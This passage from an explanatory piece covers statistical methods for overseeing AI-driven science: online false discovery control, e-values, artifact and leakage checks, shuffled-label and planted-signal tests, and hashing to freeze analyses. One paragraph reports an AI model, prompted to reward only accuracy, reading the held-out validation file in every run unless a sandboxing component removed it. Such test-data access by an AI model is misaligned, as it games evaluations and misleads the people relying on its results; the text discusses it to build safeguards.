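Separate studies are cheaper than one large study when every measurement costs money. Only the first study has to measure all million patterns. The next three measure 50,075, 2,564 and 176, so the four together take about a quarter of the measurements that one study of 4n people would. *Marker selection for whole-genome association studies with two-stage designs* gives cost as the primary reason for working in stages. The saving disappears if a single laboratory run measures every feature at once. Replication by other teams can also expose some artifacts that one large study would only confirm.

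### Planning around an exaggerated effect

Significant results tend to overestimate the true effect, a bias called the winner's curse, so a replication planned around one can be too small. Colquhoun simulated comparisons between two groups whose true difference was 1.0 and averaged only the significant results. The average was 1.14 at a power of 0.78, 1.4 at 0.46, and 1.8 at 0.22. If an overseer planned a replication around 1.8, it would include less than a third of the people it needed, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Its power would be about 0.34 instead of the intended 0.8, and requiring three such replications in a row to succeed would keep only 4% of the real patterns.

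Exaggeration can be severe at ordinary sample sizes. In *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry*, Ebadi, Kaderi and colleagues (2026) drew repeated subsamples from the brain recordings of 2,874 children and teenagers, some healthy and some with conditions such as autism. With 30 people per group, which is typical of the field, statistical power was about 10%, and 98.6% of significant features overstated the effect more than fivefold. Effect size was measured as the share of variance explained, which grows roughly with the square of the difference between groups, so a fivefold overstatement means the difference appeared a little over twice its true size. Some subsamples even reversed the direction of the effect.

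Stricter thresholds make the exaggeration worse because only the most extreme estimates pass them, as *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* notes for brain imaging. It is safer to make the replication large enough to detect the minimum effect stated in the claim.

### Hypotheses that keep coming

An agent may propose hypotheses for months, each prompted by the last result, so nobody knows in advance how many tests there will be. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) point out in *Online multiple hypothesis testing* that rerunning it as the list grows can reverse earlier decisions. The overseer could instead divide a total significance level of 0.05 among the tests, giving the first 0.025, the second 0.0125 and so on. But by the twentieth test the threshold would be about 5 × 10⁻⁸, making later discoveries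 almost impossible.

In newer methods, each test uses some of the allowance and each discovery adds to it. This is safe because a longer list of accepted findings can contain more false ones without the false share rising. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2015) introduced one of these methods, LORD, in which the threshold rises after a discovery and falls as further tests fail. In an example from *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025), the threshold starts at 0.00027 and rises to 0.00247 after a first discovery. The second hypothesis then fails with a p-value of 0.048, which would have passed at 0.05, and the threshold drops to 0.00057. Testing the most promising hypotheses first helps because early discoveries raise the thresholds for later tests.

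Sargsyan also simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 (10%) were real. Testing each at a fixed threshold of 0.05 found about 128 of the real effects (64%) and about 90 false ones, so 41% of the discoveries were false. LORD found about 58 of the real effects (29%) and usually one false one or none, with a false discovery rate of 1.1%. The target rate was 5%, so LORD was stricter than necessary and missed some real effects it could have found.

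Sargsyan mainly proposes building this accounting into the software around the AI. The AI writes the analysis code, but a fixed program computes the p-value, applies the LORD threshold and updates the budget, so every hypothesis is counted. A separate component, not yet connected to the rest, removes the validation data from the environment where the AI's code runs. Sargsyan tested this component on code from a model whose prompt rewarded only accuracy and told it to load any test data it could find. The code read the validation file every time without the component and never with it.

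Counting tests does not help if the p-values are wrong. One common test treats overlapping portions of the data as independent, and in Sargsyan's trials it gave p-values below 0.05 in 37% of cases where there was no difference. On a small wine dataset, it produced three discoveries that cleared LORD's thresholds, but a valid test on separate data supported none of them.

### Evidence that accumulates

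P-values also cause trouble when an AI decides after each experiment whether to run another, because anyone who keeps adding data until the p-value falls below 0.05 will eventually succeed, even if there is no effect. E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payout from fair bets against the null hypothesis, where a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching $20. An overseer who requires a score of at least 1/α therefore keeps the false-positive rate at or below α, no matter when the AI stops.

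Researchers can multiply the scores from successive experiments, provided each score is valid given the earlier results. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) shows that they can also average scores for the same hypothesis. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) argues that only methods based on e-values are admissible when researchers may stop collecting data at any time.

Huang and colleagues built their system, POPPER, on this idea. One AI agent proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis after seeing only descriptions of the available datasets. A second agent tests it and returns a p-value, p, which POPPER converts into the e-value κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1. Their worked example is consistent with κ = 0.5, which gives an e-value of 0.5/√p.

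The hypothesis in that example is that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The first test had a p-value of 1.0, for a score of 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, for a score of 5.33, and multiplying the two scores gave a running total of 2.67. The third produced no result. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047 and brought the total to 30.78, which matches the product of the scores if the third test counts as a p-value of 1. POPPER accepts a hypothesis at α = 0.1 once the total reaches 10. This flexibility means a single test has to provide stronger evidence, since it would need a p-value of 0.0025 to reach 10 by itself.

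On shuffled data, where every hypothesis was false, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of them across three benchmarks, close to its 10% target. It accepted 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. Combining the p-values with Fisher's method, an older technique, raised the false acceptance rate to between 17% and 31%. Nine computational biologists performed about as well as POPPER on one benchmark but took nearly ten times as long.

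These results depend on each test following from the hypothesis. When Huang and colleagues removed the step in which a model checks this, false acceptances rose to 34% on one benchmark. They reached 78% with a weaker model running the whole system. Fa and Culjak object that POPPER only reanalyses existing databases, so a correlation can pass as evidence that a gene regulates something.

POPPER controls the error for one hypothesis at a time. If 100 of an AI's 1,000 hypotheses were real, a system with α at 0.1 and power at 0.6 would accept 60 real ones and 90 false ones. Xu and colleagues describe a rule for whole streams, e-LOND, which accepts hypothesis number t if its e-value is at least 1/α_t, where

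α_t = δ × γ_t × (discoveries so far + 1)

Here δ is the false discovery rate the overseer will tolerate, and the γ_t are fractions, fixed in advance, that add up to no more than 1. With δ at 0.05 and fractions of 1/(t(t+1)), the hundredth hypothesis would need an e-value of about 202,000 if no earlier hypothesis had passed, and about 20,200 if nine had. These thresholds are high, but the rule works however the tests depend on one another. An agent that keeps returning to the same data needs such a rule. Xu and colleagues also derive versions that accept more hypotheses with the same guarantee.

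### When nobody knows R

The obvious objection to the formula is that nobody knows R for an AI's claims. Ioannidis faced related criticism. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a response also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, called his argument partly circular, because its model lets even good studies provide only modest evidence. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* reports complaints that the model assumes too few true hypotheses and classifies effects of every size as either true or false. Including a minimum effect size in the claim solves the second problem, but the number of true hypotheses has to be estimated from data.

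An AI's past hit rate is the best basis for estimating what share of its claims are real. Suppose 200 of its earlier claims each went through one replication, with α at 0.05 and power at 0.8, and 50 passed. If a share s of the claims were real, the expected pass rate is 0.8s + 0.05(1−s). Setting this equal to the observed 25% gives an s of about 27%, which corresponds to odds (R) of 0.36 that a claim is real. About 85% of the claims that passed were then real, or roughly 79% to 90% after allowing for chance variation in the pass rate. With only 20 claims and 5 passes, s could be anywhere from 1% to 52%.

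If a new AI has no track record, the overseer can use the field's record instead. Nine of the 94 Alzheimer's blood proteins had significant effects when retested. If the retest had a power of 0.8, that would mean about 6% of the 94 had real effects. Any such rate applies only to similar claims. It may change when developers update the model, and it will be too high if the operators sent only the most promising claims for testing.

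A complete list of p-values also gives information about R. False patterns have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so doubling the number above 0.5 gives a rough count of the false patterns. *SAFFRON* (2018) builds a related estimate into an online method, which can then test less cautiously when many patterns are real. The rough count is usable with 200 real patterns among 2,000 but useless with 100 among a million, because chance alone then shifts it by about 1,000.

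The overseer can also work out how large R must be for a claim to be 90% likely to be true. For a claim that passed all four tests in the million-pattern example, R must be at least one real pattern for every 7,300 false ones. For a claim that passed a single study at 5 × 10⁻⁸ with a power of 0.8, it must be at least one for every 1.8 million. People who disagree widely about R can still agree that such a result is probably not a fluke.

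A pattern that passes could still be false, because α covers only chance. Ioannidis's model has another term, u, for the share of false patterns that pass because of bias in the design, data or analysis. Ioannidis (2007), a reply to Goodman and Greenland, points out that the share of accepted findings that are real cannot exceed R/(R + u), however strict the threshold or large the sample. If one in every thousand of the million patterns is an artifact, about 1,000 false patterns will pass every test that shares the flaw, along with at most 100 real ones. No more than about 9% of the accepted patterns will then be real.

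## Searching the data and the analysis for artifacts

A pattern that comes from a flaw in the data will pass any later test that shares the flaw. For example, if a blood marker really reflects how long the sample was stored, it will still seem to detect disease in samples set aside from the same clinic, and in any other clinic that stores patients' blood longer than healthy people's. An overseer should therefore look for artifacts before paying for a replication, especially since most of the search uses existing data, code and records.

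The checks are best done in this order, because a fault that turns up early can make the later results meaningless:

1. Trace each important feature back to its raw values.
2. Look for leakage, meaning information about the answer that reaches the model by a route that will not exist in real use.
3. Test whether the site or batch a sample came from predicts the outcome.
4. Compare the model with a simple baseline, such as age alone.
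5. Repeat the test within groups that share a known confounder, a third factor that could produce the association.
6. Run null comparisons, which set the finding against patterns known to be meaningless.

### Bacteria that were not in the tumours

In 2020, researchers at the University of California San Diego reported that almost every type of cancer has its own mix of microbes. They analysed DNA sequences from 17,625 samples in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumours and normal tissue. Their machine-learning models distinguished each of 32 types of cancer from the others, mostly with 95% to 100% accuracy. Some of the models worked on blood, which suggested a new kind of cancer test.

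Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, became suspicious because some of the microbes the models relied on live in the sea, in plants or in extreme environments, and nobody had ever reported them in humans. That did not prove the models wrong, but it led them to trace the microbe counts back to the original sequences.

Most of the supposed bacteria were human DNA. Sequencing machines produce short stretches of DNA called reads. The San Diego team took the reads that earlier software had not matched to the human genome and compared them with a database of 59,974 microbial genomes. But such software misses many human reads. In the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues re-examined, an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads remained in each sample. Many of the microbial genomes were unfinished drafts containing stretches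 of mislabelled human DNA. The database did not include the human genome, so human reads that matched those stretches were counted as bacteria.

When Gihawi and colleagues used a cleaner method, the average *Streptococcus* count in bladder samples fell from 560,000 reads to 36. In one tumour it fell from 327,985 to 1. To confirm that human reads had been counted as *Streptococcus*, they matched that tumour's reads against *Streptococcus* genomes alone. About 1.4 million matched, and 98.1% of those were human. Adding the human genome to the database cut the matches to 10,792.

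A separate error occurred in the normalization, which adjusts counts so that samples from different sequencing centres are comparable. In the raw data, 17,624 samples had no reads from Hepandensovirus, a shrimp virus, and one sample had two. After normalization, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had exactly the same value for the virus, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. The virus became the most important feature in a model for detecting adrenal cancer.

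Gihawi and colleagues then tested how far this error alone could produce the results. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 groups of microbes for which every raw count was zero, so no method could have told the cancers apart. They replaced the zeros with the normalized values and ran the San Diego team's code. The models had a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%, and 14 of the 32 did at least as well as the published ones. An overseer can test other analyses the same way, by running them on data that contain no information and checking whether they still produce a finding.

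### The defence and the retractions

The San Diego team defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, by Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024). They pointed out that the normalization software never received the cancer types. They also retrained the models within single sequencing centres and got equivalent scores from raw and normalized counts. Only about 1% of the genomes in their main database contained any human DNA, and removing all the affected groups of microbes made little difference. They still found differences between cancers when they applied their critics' method to the whole collection.

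The comparison within centres is good evidence that normalization did not create all of the signal. But it does not refute the test on empty data, which, like the published models, covered all the centres together. Information about cancer type could have entered indirectly if some centres handled mostly certain cancers, though Gihawi and colleagues could not establish exactly what went wrong. Sepich-Poore and colleagues also found that the scores dropped when they shuffled the cancer labels, but they used counts that were already normalized. Shuffling at that stage breaks any link between the labels and the counts, real or artificial, so the scores would drop either way.

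Their evidence on human DNA has similar gaps. Only about 0.003% of the reads in their simulated, purely human samples matched a microbe, but they used a smaller database than the one behind the disputed counts. The 1% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the mislabelled stretches are often sequences that the human genome repeats many times, so a single contaminated microbial genome can attract hundreds of thousands of human reads.

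*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in June 2024. According to the notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch, expert reviewers considered the criticisms and the replies and confirmed that the conclusions were no longer supported. All the authors agreed to the retraction. By then other papers had cited the work 610 times, and it had helped launch the company Micronoma.

More than a dozen studies had reused the faulty data to find further links between microbes and cancer. Their agreement with the original paper added little evidence, because they started from the same numbers. In one of them, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin claimed to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. They reanalysed their data with updated methods, could not reproduce their results and retracted the paper, as they report in their *Retraction Note* (2025).

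Ge and colleagues extended the re-examination to all 5,734 whole genomes in the collection. Half of the earlier counts they compared were at least 56 times too high. Their method could still detect a real virus. In 50 of 64 cervical tumour samples, it found more than 1,000 reads from human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, compared with one of 66 non-tumour samples. Gihawi, Wood, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer*, found some support for the original claim. They studied 8,908 patients in a separate British dataset and found clearly distinct microbes in one of 22 cancer types, colorectal cancer.

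### Leakage

The normalized values in the cancer data were a case of leakage, since they carried information about the cancer type that a new patient's blood would not contain. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, by Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), divides leakage into eight types, which fall into three groups:

- The training and test data are not properly separated. There may be no test set at all, or the same records may appear in both sets. Researchers may also process the two sets together or use both to choose features.
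- A feature gives away the answer. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether people took drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test data do not represent the cases in the claim. They may come from an earlier period than the training data, from the same patients, or from an unusually easy sample. A study of autism left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

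Choosing features with the test data included can produce an almost perfect test result from noise. Suppose an AI measures 10,000 features that have nothing to do with a disease in 50 patients and 50 healthy people. It picks the 20 that differ most between the groups, and only then sets aside half the people for testing. By the standard approximation, a score that adds up those 20 features will have an AUROC of about 0.98 in the people set aside, because their data were used to choose the features and contain the same accidental differences. Goodfire's researchers also picked their measures of fragment length from a much longer list, so an overseer would need to confirm that they did not use data from the 25 people in the test to make that choice.

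Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 fields in which researchers had found leakage, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In one genomics review, 23 of 41 papers had used the test data to choose features. The list does not measure how common leakage is across science, because it covers only fields where someone looked for leakage and found it.

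Kapoor and Narayanan also reran four studies from leading political science journals that had reported that complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression does. All four had leakage. One team, for example, had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, so an overseer needs the code and the data. Software such as Sargsyan's, which keeps an AI agent from opening the validation file, prevents only the most direct kind of leakage. The agent could still use a feature that doctors recorded after the diagnosis.

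### Whether the site predicts the outcome

A shortcut is an easy correlate that a model uses in place of the feature it is supposed to detect. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, showed how readily models learn shortcuts. They trained a standard image-recognition network to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans, a task that should be impossible. The network reached an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Medical Independent (2025).

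X-rays carry traces of where they were taken. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), from the same group, trained a network to identify the clinical centre behind each knee X-ray, and it was right more than 95% of the time. The centres also differed in their patients' demographics and medical outcomes. Knees do not record what people eat, but a network could recognise the centre from the X-ray and predict whatever was common there.

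An overseer can test for this by training a model to predict the site from the same features and checking whether the outcome differs between sites. If the model can predict the site and the outcome does differ, the site could be a shortcut. Suppose 80% of the patients but only 20% of the healthy volunteers came from one of two hospitals. A model that detected only the hospital would have an AUROC of 0.80, slightly better than Goodfire's formula.

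The same test works for the scanner, the date, the technician, the storage time and the order in which a laboratory ran the samples. Run order was a problem in some well-known ovarian cancer data. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents software for detecting shortcuts in medical images, cites a case in which the scanner perfectly predicted whether an image had a hip fracture label. When the overlap is complete, statistics cannot separate the effect of the disease from that of the machine, so someone has to collect new samples.

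With images, researchers can also hide the part that should matter. If a model still detects lung disease with the lungs covered, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* reports that this method gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but that the scores gave no evidence of them in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. A model can also rely on a shortcut that lies inside the region that should matter.

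### Simple baselines and known confounders

A complicated model may have learned something that doctors already know. If the people with Alzheimer's in a study are five years older than the others on average, and ages within each group have a standard deviation of seven years, age alone gives an AUROC of about 0.69. A blood test that scored 0.70 in that study would predict Alzheimer's barely better than age does. The overseer should ask how well the best simple predictor scores on the same people, and whether adding the new marker improves that score.

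Muhammad Dawood and colleagues made this comparison for AI models that predict a tumour's genetic features from microscope images. Their 2026 study covered more than 8,000 samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. Pathologists already assign a tumour a grade when they look at it under the microscope. For some predictions, the models were right just over 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for a prediction from the grade alone, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*.

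Dawood and colleagues also found that models were predicting one biomarker from others that tend to occur with it. Mutations in the gene BRAF are more common in colorectal tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that the tumour's DNA repair has failed. A model can therefore appear to detect BRAF mutations when it is actually detecting MSI.

A hypothetical example shows how well this can work. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and half of those have a BRAF mutation. Of the other 800 tumours, 40 have the mutation. A model that detects only MSI flags 100 of the 140 tumours with BRAF mutations and 100 of the 860 without, for an AUROC of 0.80. But within each group, with or without MSI, it cannot distinguish which tumours have the mutation, so its AUROC is 0.5.

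Testing within such groups is called stratification. When Dawood and colleagues tested the models only on tumours with MSI, or only on high-grade breast cancers, accuracy fell substantially. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes their warning that confusing MSI with a BRAF mutation would mislead doctors choosing a treatment. An overall score can hide these errors, which would affect patients whose tumours have one feature without the other.

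Stratifying splits the sample into smaller groups, so a real pattern may fail to reach significance in any of them. It also works only for factors that someone measured.

### Comparing a signature with random genes

An ordinary significance test compares a finding with no association at all, which can be far too weak a standard. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested three gene signatures unrelated to cancer, taken from studies of laughter after meals, mice that had lost fights, and where in the body skin cells came from. All three predicted survival in 295 women with breast cancer.

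Venet and colleagues then collected 47 published breast cancer signatures, most of which other researchers had used to argue that a particular biological mechanism mattered in the disease. For each signature, they drew 1,000 random sets with the same number of genes and measured how well each set predicted survival. To pass, a signature had to do better than at least 95% of its random sets. Twenty-eight signatures failed, including 11 that did worse than the typical random set. Among random sets of more than 100 genes, over 90% predicted survival significantly at the 0.05 threshold.

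The reason is that cell proliferation, the rate at which a tumour's cells divide, affects much of the data. Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and 58% of the genes that Venet and colleagues examined rose or fell with an index of proliferation. Almost any large set of genes therefore measures proliferation to some extent. When the researchers adjusted the data for the index, most of the signatures lost nearly all their ability to predict survival. Others had tried to remove the effect by deleting the genes known to control cell division, but too many of the remaining genes also reflected proliferation.

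Replication would not have exposed this. Venet and colleagues repeated the analysis in a second group of patients and with a different outcome, the return of the cancer. The same signatures did best, and the sets of results correlated at 0.97 or higher. Proliferation affects tumours everywhere, so its influence appears in every cohort.

The comparison refutes the claim that a signature's particular genes, or the mechanism they stand for, have a special role in the disease, but not the claim that the signature predicts survival. A signature that only measures proliferation can still predict which patients will do badly, and Venet and colleagues confirmed that 42 of the 47 signatures did predict survival. An AI that reports a signature along with a biological explanation is making both claims, and the overseer should test them separately.

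### An audit of an AI scientist

KOSMOS is an AI system that searches the literature, analyses data and proposes hypotheses without human help. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) audited three of its claims about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They reconstructed each analysis and compared its result with those from thousands of random genes or gene sets. They judged one claim supported, one ambiguous and one false.

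The claim they judged false was that cells with more active DNA repair genes before radiation show a stronger response from p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. Complete data existed for only four cell lines. The correlation was −0.40, in the opposite direction to the claim, and 75.6% of random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. Four cell lines could hardly have shown whether the claim was true, because four items can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match between the rankings would have had a p-value of 0.083. The claim is better described as untested than false, but KOSMOS had no basis for presenting it as a discovery.

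The ambiguous claim was that a 12-gene signature predicts whether prostate cancer will return after radiotherapy. In 248 patients, the signature had a concordance index of 0.613. This index is like AUROC but also accounts for how soon the cancer returns, and 0.5 again means guessing. Only 1.7% of random 12-gene signatures did as well, but 37% had an effect at least as large when measured by the hazard ratio. The concordance index is probably the fairer comparison, because a hazard ratio also depends on how widely a score varies between patients. The signature predicts only modestly by either measure, and Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that it mostly tracks proliferation.

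In the supported claim, KOSMOS had named two genes whose activity was supposed to predict how strongly breast cancer cells respond to radiation, but only one clearly outperformed random genes. OGT had a correlation of 0.23 with the response, which 34% of random genes equalled or exceeded. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, and only 0.39% of random genes equalled or exceeded that.

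Even the CDO1 result is weaker than it appears because Nusrat and Nusrat, as they acknowledge, tested it on the same data that KOSMOS had searched. With 16 cell lines, about 50 of 20,000 unrelated genes would have a correlation of 0.70 or stronger by chance. If KOSMOS found CDO1 by scanning all the genes, a comparison with random single genes was bound to favour it. A fair comparison would repeat the whole search on meaningless data and record the best gene each time. CDO1 also needs to be tested in new cell lines.

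### Shuffled labels

The overseer can repeat a search on meaningless data by randomly shuffling the labels "ill" and "healthy". They rerun the entire analysis after each shuffle and record the score, perhaps 1,000 times. If 5 of the 1,000 shuffled runs score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (5 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.006. This p-value accounts for the number of features the AI tried, as long as every run repeats the full search.

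The labels have to be shuffled before any step that uses them. In the example of 10,000 useless features, rerunning everything on shuffled labels would again give an AUROC of about 0.98, which would expose the leak. If the AI kept the 20 features it had already chosen and shuffled the labels afterwards, the score would fall to about 0.5 and the analysis would seem sound.

Ordinary shuffling does not detect site effects, because it also breaks the link between site and disease. Shuffling labels only within each site preserves that link, since each hospital keeps its original numbers of ill and healthy people. In the example of two hospitals, a model that recognises only the hospital would still score 0.80 on these shuffled labels. The real model would therefore have to beat 0.80, instead of 0.5, to show that it had found anything besides the hospital.

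### Decoys and knockoffs

Decoys are fake features that the overseer mixes in with the real ones. The simplest kind is a copy of a real feature with its values shuffled among the people in the study. If an AI searches 10,000 real features and 10,000 decoys and reports 200 of the real features and 10 of the decoys, then about 10 of the 200 are probably false findings too.

Shuffled copies are too weak a comparison when the real features are correlated with one another. A shuffled copy of a gene loses its link to proliferation, so in breast cancer data almost any real gene would outperform it. Statisticians can instead construct copies called knockoffs, which have the same correlations with the other features as the originals do but are made without using the outcome.

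The AI then gives each original and each knockoff a score for how much it helps to predict the outcome. Let W be the original's score minus its knockoff's score. If a feature adds nothing to the others, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values indicates how many of the large positive ones are false. To keep the expected share of false findings at or below q, the overseer accepts every feature with W of at least t, where t is the smallest positive cut-off for which

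(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

If 60 originals beat their knockoffs by at least t and 2 knockoffs beat their originals by as much, the ratio is (1 + 2)/60, or 5%. Knockoffs help remove flukes and features that merely accompany a more informative one, but they do not remove artifacts. If a protein's level depends on which machine measured it, and the patients' samples went through a different machine, the real protein can still beat its knockoff.

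### Planted signals

The overseer also needs to know what a search misses, and can find out by adding an effect of known size to real data and checking whether the AI reports it. For instance, the overseer could slightly raise the level of one randomly chosen protein in all the patients. If the AI finds 60 of 100 planted signals, its power for effects of that size is about 0.6. Running the same search on data with shuffled labels gives the false-positive rate. The overseer can then use these measured values, rather than theoretical ones, in Ioannidis's formula for the share of findings that are true.

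A naturally occurring signal can sometimes serve as the planted one, as papillomavirus did for Ge and colleagues. Researchers can also assemble a set of known answers, as Ghaddar, Blaser and De (2025) did in *Revisiting the cancer microbiome using PRISM*. They tested their software for finding microbes on 62,006 detections already known to be true or false, but caution that the software does not replace physical controls in the laboratory.

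An overseer can test both the AI and the site checks by planting an artifact in the data. For example, the overseer could raise the recorded level of one protein in every sample from the hospital that supplied most of the patients. If the AI reports that protein as a disease marker without mentioning the hospital, it probably misses real site effects too. The overseer can also run the site checks on the altered data, and if they show nothing unusual, they are too weak.

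### Artifacts nobody has thought of

All of these checks, even those that use planted artifacts, depend on the overseer already knowing what kind of artifact to look for. The Dartmouth researchers tried to remove the shortcuts in their knee X-rays and had little success. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* quotes one of them, Brandon Hill, as saying that a model kept from learning one shortcut will learn another it had previously ignored. The researchers found that a model could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

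An AI could widen the search by listing hundreds of possible artifacts and testing each one against the records, and interpretability tools can help identify suspect features of the data. But the records are incomplete, and checking them won't reveal a freezer failure that nobody wrote down. The errors in the cancer data came to light partly because biologists knew that the microbes made no sense. An expert has much less basis for questioning a pattern such as fragment length, which no theory predicted.

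## Preregistering and freezing the analysis

A search for artifacts usually leads to changes in the analysis, such as dropping a bad batch, adjusting for age or removing patients whose samples thawed. Each change may be sensible, but people who can see the test result can keep making changes until the claim passes. The overseer therefore has to freeze the analysis, which means fixing the model and all its processing steps, before anyone opens the test data. Preregistration puts the hypothesis and the analysis on a dated, public record before anyone sees that data, so outsiders can later check that the analysis was frozen.

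### What has to be fixed

The table shows what this involves for the earlier claim that Goodfire's fragment-length formula reaches an AUROC of at least 0.70 in memory-clinic patients.

| What to fix | Example | What someone could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The 11 weights and the constant in the formula | Refit the formula to the new patients |
| Processing code | The exact software version that turns raw DNA reads into fragment lengths | Try several ways of filtering the reads |
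| Cut-off | A score above 0.6 counts as positive | Pick the cut-off that best separates this group |
| Outcome | Alzheimer's on a brain scan, read by someone who doesn't know the score | Switch to the doctor's diagnosis if it fits better |
| Exclusions | Plasma frozen more than two hours after collection | Drop patients whom the formula got wrong |
| Test statistic | AUROC | Report sensitivity instead |
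| Pass mark | 0.77 or higher confirms the claim; 0.62 or lower refutes it | Call 0.66 a success |

Leaving a few of these choices open can spoil the test. Four definitions of the outcome, three exclusion rules and five cut-offs make 60 possible analyses. If the 60 were independent, a worthless formula would have a 95% chance of passing the 0.05 threshold in at least one of them. In practice the analyses overlap, so the chance is lower but still well above 5%.

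The processing code also has to be frozen, which is easy to overlook. Many pipelines rescale each measurement by the average of all samples in the batch, so a patient's score depends on the other patients in that batch. A frozen pipeline has to use averages from the discovery data, or the scoring formula effectively changes with every new batch.

Some pipelines use a language model, for instance to decide from doctors' notes who has dementia. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives a template for registering such a study. It covers the exact prompts, the settings that control how randomly the model answers, and the rules for handling answers that don't fit the required format.

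### Proving that a file has not changed

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so capitalizing one letter produces a very different hash. Anyone with the file can compute its hash, but nobody has published a way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

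To freeze an analysis, the developers put the model's weights, the code and the written plan into one archive and post its hash on a public registry, which records the date. After the test they give the archive to the overseer, who computes the hash again. If the hashes match, the archive has not changed since that date. A company that wants to protect its model can keep the archive secret until it hands it over.

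The overseer has to run the archived program to confirm that it produced the reported scores, because a hash cannot show this. Some models give slightly different outputs on different hardware, so the plan should state how large a difference is acceptable. Alternatively, the developers can score every patient in the test and post the hash of those scores before they receive the diagnoses. If a hashed file is very short, such as a single cut-off, a rival could hash every plausible value until one matched, so the developers should add a long random string before hashing.

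None of this requires anyone to understand the model. Pleiades is a long file of numbers, and hashing it is no harder in principle than hashing the 11-weight formula. An opaque model is easier to freeze than a human expert, because a radiologist who hears how the test is going may read the next scan differently. Freezing is difficult when outsiders can reach the model only through a company's servers, because the overseer cannot hash its weights and the company may update it during the test. The company would have to keep the old version running or deposit a copy with someone else.

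### The Duke chemotherapy signatures

In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported that the activity of certain genes in a tumour could predict which chemotherapy drug would work. They had derived these gene signatures by comparing laboratory-grown cancer cells that were sensitive to a drug with ones that resisted it. Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method and asked two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to look into it.

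The published description was too vague to follow, so Baggerly and Coombes used the data and the results to work out what the Duke team must have done. Their account, *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (2009), is mostly a list of simple mistakes. Some of the gene lists were off by one row, so each entry named the gene next to the right one. For some drugs, the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were reversed, which could have steered patients towards a drug their tumours would resist. Some test samples appeared more than once, sometimes with contradictory labels.

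By then Duke was running three clinical trials that used the signatures to choose drugs for people with lung or breast cancer. The university suspended the trials in late 2009 and restarted them a few months later after an outside review. It closed them for good in 2010, after *The Cancer Letter*, a newsletter, reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. More than 100 patients had enrolled.

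The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, examined the case in *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012). It recommended that developers fully define a test, including every computational step, and lock it down before validating it on independent samples. It also recommended that no one use the test to direct treatment in a trial until it had been validated. The report emphasized computation because statisticians at the National Cancer Institute had found that a related Duke score for lung cancer could give the same patient a different risk when they reran the program.

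A locked archive would have given Baggerly and Coombes a program they could run, so they would not have had to reconstruct it. It would not have corrected the labels, because a hash shows only whether files have changed. It would not have stopped fraud either, and in 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had falsified data. But a frozen signature with reversed labels would have done badly in new patients whose outcome data Duke did not control, and nobody could have adjusted it afterwards to hide that.

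### Whether preregistration changes results

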